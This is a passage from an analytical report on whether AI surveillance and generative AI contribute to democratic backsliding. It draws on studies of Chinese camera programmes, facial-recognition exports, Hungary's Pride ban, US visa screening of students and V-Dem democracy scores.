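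Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, along with three waves of camera projects in about 660 counties. Surveillance increased arrests of activists. In a separate comparison based on the first wave, it increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts, while spending on welfare and other public goods fell. Xu argues that rulers have to keep the wider population content with public benefits when they can't identify committed opponents, but find it cheaper to detain those opponents once they can.

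Past political arrests did not predict which counties received the cameras early, so it is less likely that the government chose the most rebellious counties first. However, the detention records are incomplete, and much of the system was not AI. The study is better evidence of how a government uses information about its opponents than of the effect of a particular technology.

Information had a similar effect in Syria's civil war. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, found that government violence was more targeted where people had internet access, and more indiscriminate where the government restricted it. Online communication helps the opposition organise but also helps the government find particular people. A fall in indiscriminate violence can therefore accompany more effective repression. As in China, no independent court could reliably stop the government from acting on what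 it learned.

### The trade in facial recognition

Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest were also more likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines who bought their products, using data on 1,636 international AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215. The count comes from company announcements and news reports, so it misses secret sales. It also includes some sales to private companies and gives large and small contracts equal weight.

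The researchers used Polity scores, a common measure of how democratic a country is, to divide the hundred largest economies into 48 mature democracies and 52 autocracies or weak democracies. On average, the autocracies and weak democracies bought 2.2 systems from China and 0.8 from the United States, while the mature democracies bought 1.6 from China and 2.4 from the United States.

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. This increase is large, since these countries averaged only about one Chinese deal every six years, but it is uncertain because the estimates are only about twice their standard errors. The researchers found no significant change in imports before the unrest or in the two years after it, and no significant response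 in mature democracies. They also found no clear response in imports from the United States, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of similar size.

They then measured how elections changed between 2005–2007 and 2018–2020, using an index that covers whether the opposition could run freely, media bias, violence and election monitoring. The table shows how the index changed for each additional standard deviation of surveillance AI that a country imported in years of high unrest. A negative number means elections got worse.

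| Importing countries | Imports counted | Change in election index |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | All from China | −0.53 to −0.70 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | All from the United States | −0.54 to −0.68, but imprecise |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | "Smart city" systems from China | About −0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| Mature democracies | All from China | −0.16 to +0.29, with no consistent direction |

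The difference in the first row is large, about one standard deviation of the index among these countries. But it is based on only 46 countries, and the association is much weaker for "smart city" systems, which are used for urban surveillance and whose buyers are clearly governments.

In autocracies and weak democracies, the part of the index on peaceful elections fell the most, while the part on whether the opposition could compete fairly showed no clear change. Riots and protests after a vote lower the peaceful-elections score. A country with persistent unrest could therefore score worse on the index and also count as importing AI during unrest, even if its government had not changed the electoral rules. The peaceful-elections score also fell in mature democracies once the researchers adjusted for total AI imports and unrest, so the two groups differ less than the overall index suggests.

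### Which came first

At least three sequences of events could produce the association in the first row:

1. A government faces protests and buys facial recognition. Its critics become afraid to organise, and the government then finds it easier to weaken elections.
2. A leader has already decided to stay in power at any cost. The government buys facial recognition, obstructs election monitors and harasses the opposition as parts of the same plan. Elections would have deteriorated without the cameras.
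3. An economic crisis or a disputed vote causes both the unrest that prompts the purchase and the decline in elections.

The main comparison can't show whether surveillance AI or democratic decline came first, because it uses only the beginning and end of the period. Suppose one country imports surveillance AI in 2010 and starts barring opposition candidates in 2015, while another starts barring them in 2010 and imports the technology in 2015. If both end with the same election score, they look identical in the data, although surveillance AI can't have started the decline in the second country.

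Beraja and colleagues also ran a year-by-year analysis, which found that importing more Chinese AI in a year of high unrest was associated with worse elections over the next few years. This rules out some cases in which the decline was already complete, but not cases in which a government already planned to manipulate an election when it bought the AI. A government can sign a contract within months, while its next election may be years away, so the purchase would often come before the election even if the plan was older.

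Other results in the same study suggest that the buyer's intentions matter. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Imports from the United States were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is uncertain. We would expect this if governments that were tightening control bought from any willing seller. The researchers think that AI imports and institutional erosion may be "joint outcomes" of a move toward greater political control.

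The first two sequences can also happen together. A leader who is already weakening the courts may buy facial recognition, which then makes it harder for opponents to reverse the damage. Surveillance could then explain why the decline lasted, but not why it began. Later outcomes in autocracies and weak democracies hint at this. Only 1 of the 21 that imported more Chinese AI than the median during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. However, if imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise about one time in nine. The comparison also measures whether countries became consolidated democracies, which is different from whether they backslid.

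Researchers could separate these explanations only if some governments received the technology and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their political plans. A sudden export ban or factory shutdown might provide such a comparison. The weather study in China can't separate them, because it measures unrest rather than changes to elections or courts.

### From China to a democracy

Owning surveillance AI is not enough to cause backsliding. The mature democracies in the trade data imported an average of 18 systems from all countries, more than twice the average for autocracies and weak democracies. The effect of these systems depends on whom the police can watch and what they can do to the people they identify.

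Suppose new cameras raise the chance of identifying a protester from 10% to 50%. If identified protesters face a year in prison, the expected sentence for attending rises from about five weeks to six months, and many people will stay home. If the protest is legal and the courts protect those who attend, the expected sentence remains zero. Some people may still stay away because they fear an employer or a future government, or because they don't trust the police to follow the law. We can't infer the size of that effect from the Chinese estimates, because Chinese police have many other ways to punish protesters.

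Democratic governments also have less to learn from surveillance. Xu points out that they can use elections, a free press and open debate to find out what citizens want, and limits the theory to stable dictatorships. Public exposure can also force democracies to reduce surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted the collection of phone records. Such corrections depend on journalists who can publish secrets and legislators who are willing to act on them.

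But surveillance by democracies can also be harmful. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* argues that new technologies are changing how all states, including democracies, repress people. Courts usually act after the fact. A judge may release a wrongly arrested protester the next day, when the march is already over. Legal protection is also weaker for people with fewer rights. An immigrant without legal status may risk deportation where a citizen may risk only a fine.

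Language models could make such surveillance easier to set up. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tests this by asking models to write facial-recognition code and advise on using it for surveillance. Such tests show what a model will help with, but not whether any police force uses that help.

The Chinese findings are most likely to apply in a democracy that has already lost some of its safeguards. If a government can ban peaceful marches, punish those who attend and rely on compliant judges, its police can use facial recognition much as Chinese police do, although they may lack the same network of informants. The trade study can't test this directly because it groups weak democracies with autocracies. A separate estimate for countries that began as democracies would be more relevant to backsliding, but the combined group has only 46 countries, so the estimate would probably be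 too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

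## Elected governments' use of AI against critics and opponents

In 2025 Hungary's government gave itself the power to identify and punish people who attended some peaceful protests, and the US government began using its power over visas against foreign students who criticised Israel. Court cases over both policies have produced a good public record of what the governments did, but a poorer one of how much AI contributed.

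### What incumbents have and outsiders lack

People already in office are usually responsible for democratic backsliding. In April 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged Hungary's incoming government to end rule by decree, restore judicial independence and repeal laws used to target critics. Viktor Orbán's government had created all of these problems, which no one outside government could have done.

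Incumbents can also do more with AI than outsiders can. Anyone can buy facial recognition software, but the state holds the official photographs, and only the state can make attending a march an offence and fine people for it. A rival party that identified a demonstrator could do little more than embarrass them. Incumbency is less of an advantage in persuasion, because voters could ignore Fidesz's AI campaign videos.

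Unlike people who run fake accounts, elected governments have to act through laws and officials, which courts can examine. Their abuses are therefore easier to document and, as long as courts and elections still work, easier to reverse.

### What the same act would cost without AI

We can judge what AI added to a government's act against its critics by estimating what the act would have cost without AI and how many people it could have reached. AI was necessary if the government could not have carried out the act without it at any price it would plausibly have paid. It was an accelerator if the government could have done so more slowly, at greater expense or against fewer people. It was incidental if removing it would have changed almost nothing.

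The answer depends on scale. Without AI, a police officer can identify ten well-known activists in a photograph, but not 100,000 strangers. The answer can also differ between parts of one policy, so it makes more sense to apply the test to a particular ban, fine or deportation than to a whole case.

### Hungary's facial recognition law

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate, according to ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025). Together they banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality or gender change, made attending one a petty offence, and let the police use facial recognition for any petty offence. According to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, the government said the ban would protect children and relied on a 2021 law that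 restricted what minors could see.

Three Hungarian rights groups describe the rules in a paper for the United Nations, *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). Police could use facial recognition in criminal investigations from 2015, and from 2024 for petty offences that carried a prison sentence. The 2025 change added offences punishable only by a fine, which include most of those that protesters commit. Attending a banned assembly carries a fine of up to €500, which the state can collect as a tax after 30 days even if the person has appealed. Protesters can't lawfully hide from the cameras, because covering one's face at an assembly is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

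The matching works as follows:

1. Police open a petty offence case. They can do this on the spot, without a judge, and the law does not limit how many people one case may cover.
2. They take a picture of a face from their own recordings, street cameras or any other source and send it to a system run by the Ministry of Energy.
3. The system turns the picture into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with the templates in a national register.
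4. It returns the five closest matches, and police may choose a suspect from among them.

At least four of the five matches are always wrong, so correct identification depends heavily on how carefully an officer chooses. Nobody outside the government knows how often officers choose wrongly. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked, the authorities refused to disclose the software's name or accuracy, and the police said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications.

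The courts offered organisers little protection. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, overturned one early ban, but too late for them to hold the march responsibly, and it later upheld a new ban on the rescheduled event. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that the organisers then announced a march against the ban itself. Police banned that march too, saying the organisers had "repackaged" the banned event. Under the Kúria's rulings, police can ban an assembly because one of its speakers is known to be gay or transgender.

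Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a city government event and drew a record crowd, estimated at 200,000 to 300,000. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans there and at the smaller Pride march in Pécs. The authorities announced that they would not bring petty offence cases against the Budapest participants. However, prosecutors charged the organisers of both marches in February 2026, then dropped the charges in June after the change of government, according to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026).

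AI mattered much more to the threat against ordinary participants than to the ban or the charges against the organisers, where it was incidental. A police officer can prohibit a march with a letter, and police did not need to pick the organisers out of a crowd.

Without facial recognition, the police would have had to stop people and check their identity cards. Checking 200,000 people at five minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours, or about 2,100 officers working an eight-hour shift in an angry crowd. If an officer needs one minute to choose among the five matches, facial recognition reduces this to about 3,300 hours of desk work, which the police can spread over months. AI is arguably necessary for a crowd of that size, because the police could not have stopped everyone. For a march of 200 people, it would only save them about 13 hours.

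But the police also have to process a case for each person they identify. If each fine takes half an hour of paperwork, 200,000 fines take 100,000 hours, and facial recognition reduces the total work by only about 11%. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how the police would handle thousands of cases at once, and was told only that cases "may be merged". The government could therefore easily threaten everyone, but carrying out the threat would have taken a lot of work.

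The European Union's AI Act bans most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. The Hungarian system doesn't have to run live, but rights groups argue that it counts as real-time because police can open a case and identify people during a march. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that real-time recognition of Pride participants would breach the Act, but that the Act's rules on recognition after an event did not yet apply.

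The ban began to lose force for other reasons. On 21 April 2026, nine days after Orbán lost the election, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. The police accepted that year's Budapest Pride. Bayer (2026), in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, reports that on 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to rewrite the 2021 law. The rewrite removed the provisions on which the Pride ban depended.

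Hungary's facial recognition power may have outlasted its ban on Pride. In June 2026, rights groups were still asking the new government to restore the earlier version of the facial recognition law, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to that law in the October reform. If the power remains, a future government that banned another kind of protest would already have the means to identify those who attended.

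### Visas and speech in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke" with the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, officials planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for sympathy with Hamas and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support it. EFF, a digital rights group, says tens of thousands of students are under review but that the program's full scope is unclear.

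The legal basis is the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets the secretary of state revoke visas and, on foreign policy grounds, seek to deport people who are in the country lawfully. The government describes the program as a national security measure. Jackson Lewis' *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, an early account by a law firm, says that about 300 people lost their visas under it. That figure doesn't show how many of them AI identified. From the start, officials also planned to look for people arrested at protests by searching news reports, lawsuits filed by Jewish students and a government database of foreign students.

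The source of the names is better documented for a related effort by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At a trial in July 2025, an ICE official testified that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names and written reports on between 100 and 200 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website where anonymous activists publish profiles of people they consider hostile to Israel. People had compiled that list before the program existed, so AI could at most have made it easier to identify the students on it.

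The trial arose from a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegation that the government used AI to flag speech critical of Israel. Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that noncitizens have the same right to free speech as citizens. He found "by clear and convincing evidence" that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had violated that right, according to the American Institute of Physics. The government appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) shows that it was still filing arguments on 29 October 2026.

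A second judge reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a student newspaper and an anonymous foreign student challenged the arrest, detention and deportation of students for what they had said. NOTUS's *Judge Rules Rubio’s Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right* reports that Judge Noël Wise found Rubio had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Inside Higher Ed reports, however, that another judge dismissed a suit over the government's social media checks on student visa applicants.

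Both rulings against Rubio concern why the government acted, and they would presumably have been the same if clerks had found every post by hand. A separate visa policy shows that the government can target people over speech without AI. In May 2025 the State Department told consular officers to look for visa applicants who had worked on content moderation or similar tasks, which it regards as censorship. The Knight First Amendment Institute says the government extended the policy in December to people who already had permanent residence. Its account describes no use of AI. A judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the case continues, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*.

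If a clerk without AI needs roughly 15 minutes to check a student's social media, checking 50,000 students would take 12,500 hours. Six people could do that in a year for about $600,000, a trivial sum for the federal government. Checking all of the roughly one million foreign students every month would take about 1,500 full-time staff. AI therefore speeds up a single search, but is close to necessary for permanently monitoring everyone. Public evidence is stronger for its use in single searches than in permanent monitoring.

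Since 2025 these policies have put a legal right at risk for people who can't vote, which may be part of the reason the government chose them. The state is damaging a civil liberty, and whether the damage lasts depends on the appeal and on whether the government obeys the courts. This damage is only one of many possible reasons for the recent fall in US democracy scores.

### Face recognition by immigration officers

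ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to check the faces of people they meet against government photographs. The software company Palantir has a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, which links records so that ICE can choose whom to deport and follow each case. Finding immigrants who have no right to stay is not backsliding, but these tools become relevant if officers use them against people who protest or record arrests.

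Elected governments have been accused of using AI against critics. In a court statement in January 2026, a Minnesota woman who had followed immigration officers in her car said that one of them addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. She said that three days later she lost her access to faster airport security screening. If her account is right, the government punished her for watching its officers. But the officers could have found her name from her number plate, so even in this case AI may have been incidental. Facial recognition would make a bigger difference in identifying someone on foot.

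### Mass challenges to voter registrations

In some US states, a private citizen can challenge another voter's right to be on the electoral roll. A 2021 law in Georgia confirmed that one person may challenge any number of others in the same county. Some activists now use a program called EagleAI, which compares the roll with other records, such as changes of address, and helps prepare the challenges. Columbia County in Georgia agreed in 2023 to use EagleAI to help maintain its roll.

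Despite its name, the program mainly matches lists, which computers did long before modern AI. Activists had also filed huge numbers of challenges without it. ProPublica found in 2023 that Georgians had filed about 100,000 challenges since the new law, about 89,000 of them by six people. Only around 11,000 had succeeded. AI is incidental to this practice or, at most, speeds it up modestly.

County election officials decide whether to uphold a challenge to a voter's registration, and federal law forbids systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election. These challenges would contribute to backsliding if officials accepted weak matches in bulk or removed one party's voters more readily than the other's. Better software would make such removals easier, but also easier to check, because anyone with the same records could test the matches.

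### When a supplier refuses

Companies could check a leader's power by refusing to supply a tool, much as officials can by refusing orders. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no plans for illegal surveillance but wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

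The dispute was about what the government might do, so it isn't evidence that the department had used AI to watch Americans. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the break, which suggests that one company's refusal can achieve little on its own. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

A refusal matters more when the supplier has few competitors. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that extract data from locked phones. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had used them on journalists' and activists' phones, and two months later Cellebrite cut off some Serbian customers. The tools do not depend on AI, but police who lose them can't simply replace them with more staff.

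### Fear of being identified

In June 2026, Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, presented a UN study with the broadest recent evidence that fear of surveillance keeps people from protesting or speaking. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that the study drew on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries. They described staying away from protests, avoiding certain people and censoring themselves, in democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. Some carried on but used encrypted messages or milder language.

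The testimony is good evidence that such fear exists and changes what some people do, but not of how common it is. All the witnesses had already been targets of digital surveillance, there were fewer than two per country on average, and the study did not compare them with similar people who had not been watched. The study also covers spyware and drones, and treats all surveillance as one connected system. Activists may well experience it that way, but this makes it impossible to say how much of the fear comes from AI.

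Earlier research has similar limits. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where governments have many other ways to frighten their critics.

Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee report that some organisers in Hungary cancelled their events, turned them into municipal ones or avoided topics that might bring a ban. This caution is better evidence of fear of the ban than of fear of facial recognition, because organisers risked prison and the police already knew who they were. The three groups also assert an "immense" chilling effect on participants but do not measure it.

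Fear of facial recognition may have kept people away from Budapest Pride even though the march drew a record turnout. Suppose 40,000 people would have come in an ordinary year, and anger at the ban made another 230,000 want to come. If fear of the cameras then kept 50,000 of them at home, 220,000 would still have marched, enough to break the record. Those who stayed away would probably include the people with most to lose, such as a gay teacher who isn't out at work. Still, facial recognition failed to stop the march, at least in a city whose mayor supported the event.

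The *Stanford Daily* gave more specific evidence in its complaint, alleging that foreign students turned down assignments about the war in Gaza and asked the paper to remove articles they had already written. An editor can check such requests against the paper's records, so they are more reliable evidence than a general statement that people are afraid. But the students feared deportation, and a hostile classmate could have reported them as easily as a computer program could. To find out how much the AI added to their fear, researchers would have to compare students who knew about the AI searches with students who knew only about the deportations.

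In Hungary, the fines for attending a banned march and the power to identify people by their faces came into force on the same day, 15 April 2025, so even perfect attendance records would not separate their effects on turnout. A researcher could still try to separate them by asking a random half of potential marchers to read about the facial recognition rules, telling the other half only about the fines, and comparing how many from each group attended.

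## Country-level measures of democracy before and after generative AI

The present wave of democratic decline began long before generative AI tools became widely available, so the tools did not set it off. Nord and colleagues count 12 autocratizing countries in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

| Year | Autocratizing countries | AI in political use |
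|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12 | Little or none |
| 2015 | 28 | Facial recognition, in some police forces |
| 2021 | 50 | Facial recognition, sold widely across borders, and a few deepfakes |
| 2025 | 44 | All of these, plus chatbots, cloned voices and realistic AI video |

The dates for individual countries show the same pattern. In 36 of the 44 episodes under way in 2025, the first drop came by the end of 2022. India's episode began in 2009 and Hungary's in 2010. Even among the ten countries that V-Dem added to its list in 2025, five were already declining by 2022: Cambodia, Croatia, Italy, Togo and the United Kingdom.

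Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, so only those can be cases of backsliding. Fifteen of them have since become autocracies. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018. By that classification, Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition made an existing autocracy harsher, but voters were still able to remove the government a year later, when they defeated Viktor Orbán.

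### What the timing rules out

Generative AI can't have started the trend. The dates also weaken some claims about individual countries. Romania's scores began to fall in 2021, three years before the social media campaign that led a court to annul its presidential election.

Slovakia is a more plausible case. V-Dem records its first drop in 2023, the year a fake recording of an opposition leader spread two days before the election. But Robert Fico returned to power in that election, and Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to his government's subsequent actions, such as closing the special prosecutor's office and taking control of the public broadcasters. The timing is compatible with a link to the recording but is not evidence of one.

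The timing doesn't rule out that generative AI has made some declines faster or deeper. A count of countries can't show this, because it treats a democracy that loses 0.02 points a year the same as one that loses 0.10. The fall from 50 to 44 also doesn't mean that the danger has passed. Russia and Türkiye left the list because their autocracies had become stable, and V-Dem may still add episodes that began recently.

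World averages show no general acceleration of democratic decline so far. Between 2024 and 2025, the average Electoral Democracy Index slipped from 0.485 to 0.483, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index. These figures come from a commentary in the same report by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, who consider some of the report's conclusions overstated. They object, among other things, to averages weighted by population, which India and the United States can dominate. Counting each country once makes more sense for studying the effects of AI, since each country is one case.

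However, a real effect in a few countries can barely change the average. If AI misuse had lowered the scores of ten countries by an extra 0.05 points each, the average of all 179 would have fallen by less than 0.003, which is about the size of last year's change.

The timing argument is also much weaker for older surveillance AI. Chinese companies were exporting AI systems by 2008, and Chinese police were buying facial recognition by 2013, so the technology spread while the number of autocratizing countries was rising. Smartphones and social media spread in those years too. Surveillance AI could have contributed to democratic decline in some countries, but it can't explain why the decline began in Hungary and India at a time when few governments could have bought such systems.

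### The institutions that weakened

Each theory of how AI weakens democracy predicts damage to particular institutions. V-Dem's ratings show in how many of the 44 autocratizing countries those institutions have weakened since each country's autocratization began.

| Mechanism | Damage to expect | Countries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper censorship | More government censorship of the media | 32 |
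| Surveillance | More repression of civil society groups | 30 |
| False consensus | More harassment of journalists | 23 |
| Replacing officials | Less impartial public administration | 21 |
| Cheap persuasion by incumbents | Less free and fair elections | 20 |
| Loss of shared evidence | Fewer real investigations by the legislature | 20 |

Country-level data offer some support for every proposed mechanism, which is a reason to distrust all of that support. Media censorship is the most common tactic, used by 73% of autocratizing governments, but that figure would be much the same if none of them had ever used a language model. Governments censored newspapers and harassed reporters long before they had AI, and most of these episodes of autocratization began before 2022.

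The order in which parts of democracy decline is still somewhat informative. Governments take control of the media and civil society first, and damage to elections is less common. The four principal investigators found that, among countries that still hold regular elections, average election quality has been flat for a decade. This pattern fits theories in which AI helps governments silence critics better than theories in which AI is used to win votes by deception. It also fits Nancy Bermeo's 2016 account of executive aggrandizement, which explains the pattern without AI.

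Some of the recent decline is unrelated to these mechanisms. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, and the four principal investigators treat the return of coups as a separate trend from the gradual erosion of democracy by elected leaders.

A change in the mix of tactics after 2022 would be better evidence of AI's effect than the mix itself. The change that stands out is in repression of civil society groups, which had worsened in 22 of 45 autocratizing countries in V-Dem's previous report and in 30 of 44 in the latest. AI surveillance could have contributed by making activists easier to find. But ten countries joined the list of autocratizing countries and eleven left it between the two reports, and that turnover alone could have shifted the share. Nord and colleagues also describe governments using restrictive laws, which parliaments can pass without AI, to monitor or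 criminalise activists' work.

### The American decline of 2025

The most important recent fall was in the United States, where the Liberal Democracy Index dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year loss in American data that go back to 1789. The score for constraints by the legislature fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one third, though the published figures show a 29% loss. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, and constraints by the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

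The scores for clean elections, suffrage and elected officials held steady, but the 2025 score for clean elections largely repeats experts' judgement of the 2024 vote, because they rate most election items only in years with a national election. Their first chance to revise it will be the November 2026 midterms.

Congress accounts for the largest part of the damage. Experts lowered their rating of whether it investigates the executive in practice from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The administration also cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) blames both chambers for following the party line. A president can escape congressional oversight without AI if his party controls Congress and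 won't challenge him.

AI might have contributed earlier, by helping Trump win in 2024, but nothing from that campaign suggests that it decided the result. AI's role in the loss of free expression is better documented, because officials planned to use it to search foreign students' posts. But removing AI from the visa program would not end the president's lawsuits against newspapers, White House control over which reporters may cover him, or the use of federal money to pressure universities, all of which Nord and colleagues also list.

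The American case also bears on the theory that AI will let leaders do without officials who might refuse an order. By one estimate, more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025. Trump also dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government, at at least 17 agencies. The administration was removing potential obstacles by dismissing people and appointing loyal ones, as leaders did long before AI. The theory would become relevant if AI systems took over the work of those who left.

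Orbán took about four years to produce a decline as large as the one in the United States, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia took eight, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Türkiye took about ten. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five of them through military coups. Nord and colleagues offer a political explanation for what makes the United States unusual: an anti-pluralist movement took over one of the two parties in a rigid two-party system. A faster decline is what one would expect if AI were accelerating backsliding, but a determined president with a loyal majority could also produce one.

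### Whether the experts have become too pessimistic

Most of these findings depend on experts' judgement. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the world had been backsliding much. They collected indicators that need little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election, and found hardly any global decline. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to get round it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed.

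Little and Meng suggested that news coverage of backsliding had made experts stricter. Their argument comes down to a simple sum:

Change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

If every expert became slightly harsher, the average score could fall by 0.02 even though institutions hadn't changed. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for differences between experts, and a shift they all share creates no such difference. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a reply from V-Dem scholars, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) concede that the model probably couldn't correct for this.

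Knutsen and colleagues mainly object that Little and Meng measured something else. A count of election results can miss executive aggrandizement. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral index, that index has a correlation of only 0.16 with Little and Meng's. Freedom House, which publishes its own democracy ratings, made a similar point in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Knutsen and colleagues add that experts rate specific items with defined answers rather than "democracy" as a whole, which leaves less room for a general mood to affect their ratings.

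Little and Meng had an answer to the first objection. If leaders had become better at subtle methods, they should be winning more elections, and they were not. This is a fair challenge to claims about the world as a whole, but it is a poor test for any one country. Hungary's 2026 election counts as a healthy change of power on their measure, though Fidesz had spent 16 years weakening the institutions around it. (Little and Meng accept that Hungary has backslid.)

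V-Dem scholars later tested for pessimism directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the others answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant.

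The researchers also asked experts about the trend in their country's restaurants. Those who had just thought about global democracy rated it at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant drop. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that pessimism about global democracy affects experts' views on subjects they have no special knowledge of, but not their views on democracy, their own field. The data don't quite establish this, because the uncertainty range for the democracy result includes a drop as large as the one for restaurants, and changing the order of questions is a weak way to alter a view that nearly nine in ten already hold.

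Their analysis of actual V-Dem ratings suggests that experts' pessimism has a small effect at most. They estimated that ratings of liberal democracy would change by −0.03 over about a decade if experts were as pessimistic as those in the survey, and by +0.04 if experts were equally optimistic. A fall from the top of the scale to the bottom would be −1. The gap of 0.07 is much smaller than the American decline. But the average change in those ratings was only −0.03, so even a small bias could account for much of a worldwide average. Some of the gap may not be bias, since experts who watch their own country decline may reasonably become more pessimistic about the world.

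For AI, the dispute mostly affects claims about a global trend. Little and Meng's election data end in 2020, so they can't show what happened after ChatGPT's release. Extending them would be worthwhile, because if AI helps incumbents persuade voters, ruling parties should eventually become harder to defeat.

### When the experts worry about AI

General pessimism would lower scores everywhere by roughly the same amount, so a comparison between countries would largely cancel it out. Worry about AI could bias the comparison more, because it is likely to be strongest in countries where AI misuse has made the news.

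Two equally fair elections in different countries can get different ratings if a deepfake of a candidate dominates the headlines for a week in one country, even if it changes few votes. If three of the five experts who rate that election lower their score from 4 to 3, the average rating falls by 0.6 before V-Dem's adjustments, while the other country's rating doesn't change. A researcher who then compares AI misuse with democracy scores would find an association between misuse and less democratic elections that the experts' scoring created.

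The experts might also be right to lower the score. If the governing party made the deepfake and used state television to spread it, the election was less fair. The score alone doesn't show whether the experts were responding to that unfairness or to the alarm. A drop in an unrelated item in the same month, such as the independence of the high court, would suggest alarm. Marquardt and colleagues did not test for worry about AI in their survey, but they could repeat their experiment with a question about AI in place of the one about global trends.

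Researchers can reduce the problem by relying less on overall judgements. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues) uses observable facts to approximate experts' scores, which leaves less room for changes in the experts' mood. Researchers can also record individual events, such as a ban on a march or the dismissal of a judge. Such records are hard to combine into scores for comparing countries, according to Democratic Erosion (2025). But they have an advantage for research on AI, because researchers can investigate whether anyone used AI in each event and whether it made a difference.

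### Scores for vulnerability to AI

CORDA, a pilot index, scores 27 countries on how well placed they are to withstand backsliding that AI makes worse. The score covers five sources of weakness: economic inequality, a polluted information environment, divisions within the elite, a state that can't keep up with technology companies, and polarization. Denmark has the best score, 86.2, and China the worst, 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies.

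That ranking largely reflects how the index works. Of its 117 indicators, 88 measure the general health of a democracy and 29 concern AI. By design, it also penalises authoritarian states more heavily for the same level of AI capability. It would therefore rate healthy democracies as safer whether or not AI had harmed any democracy.

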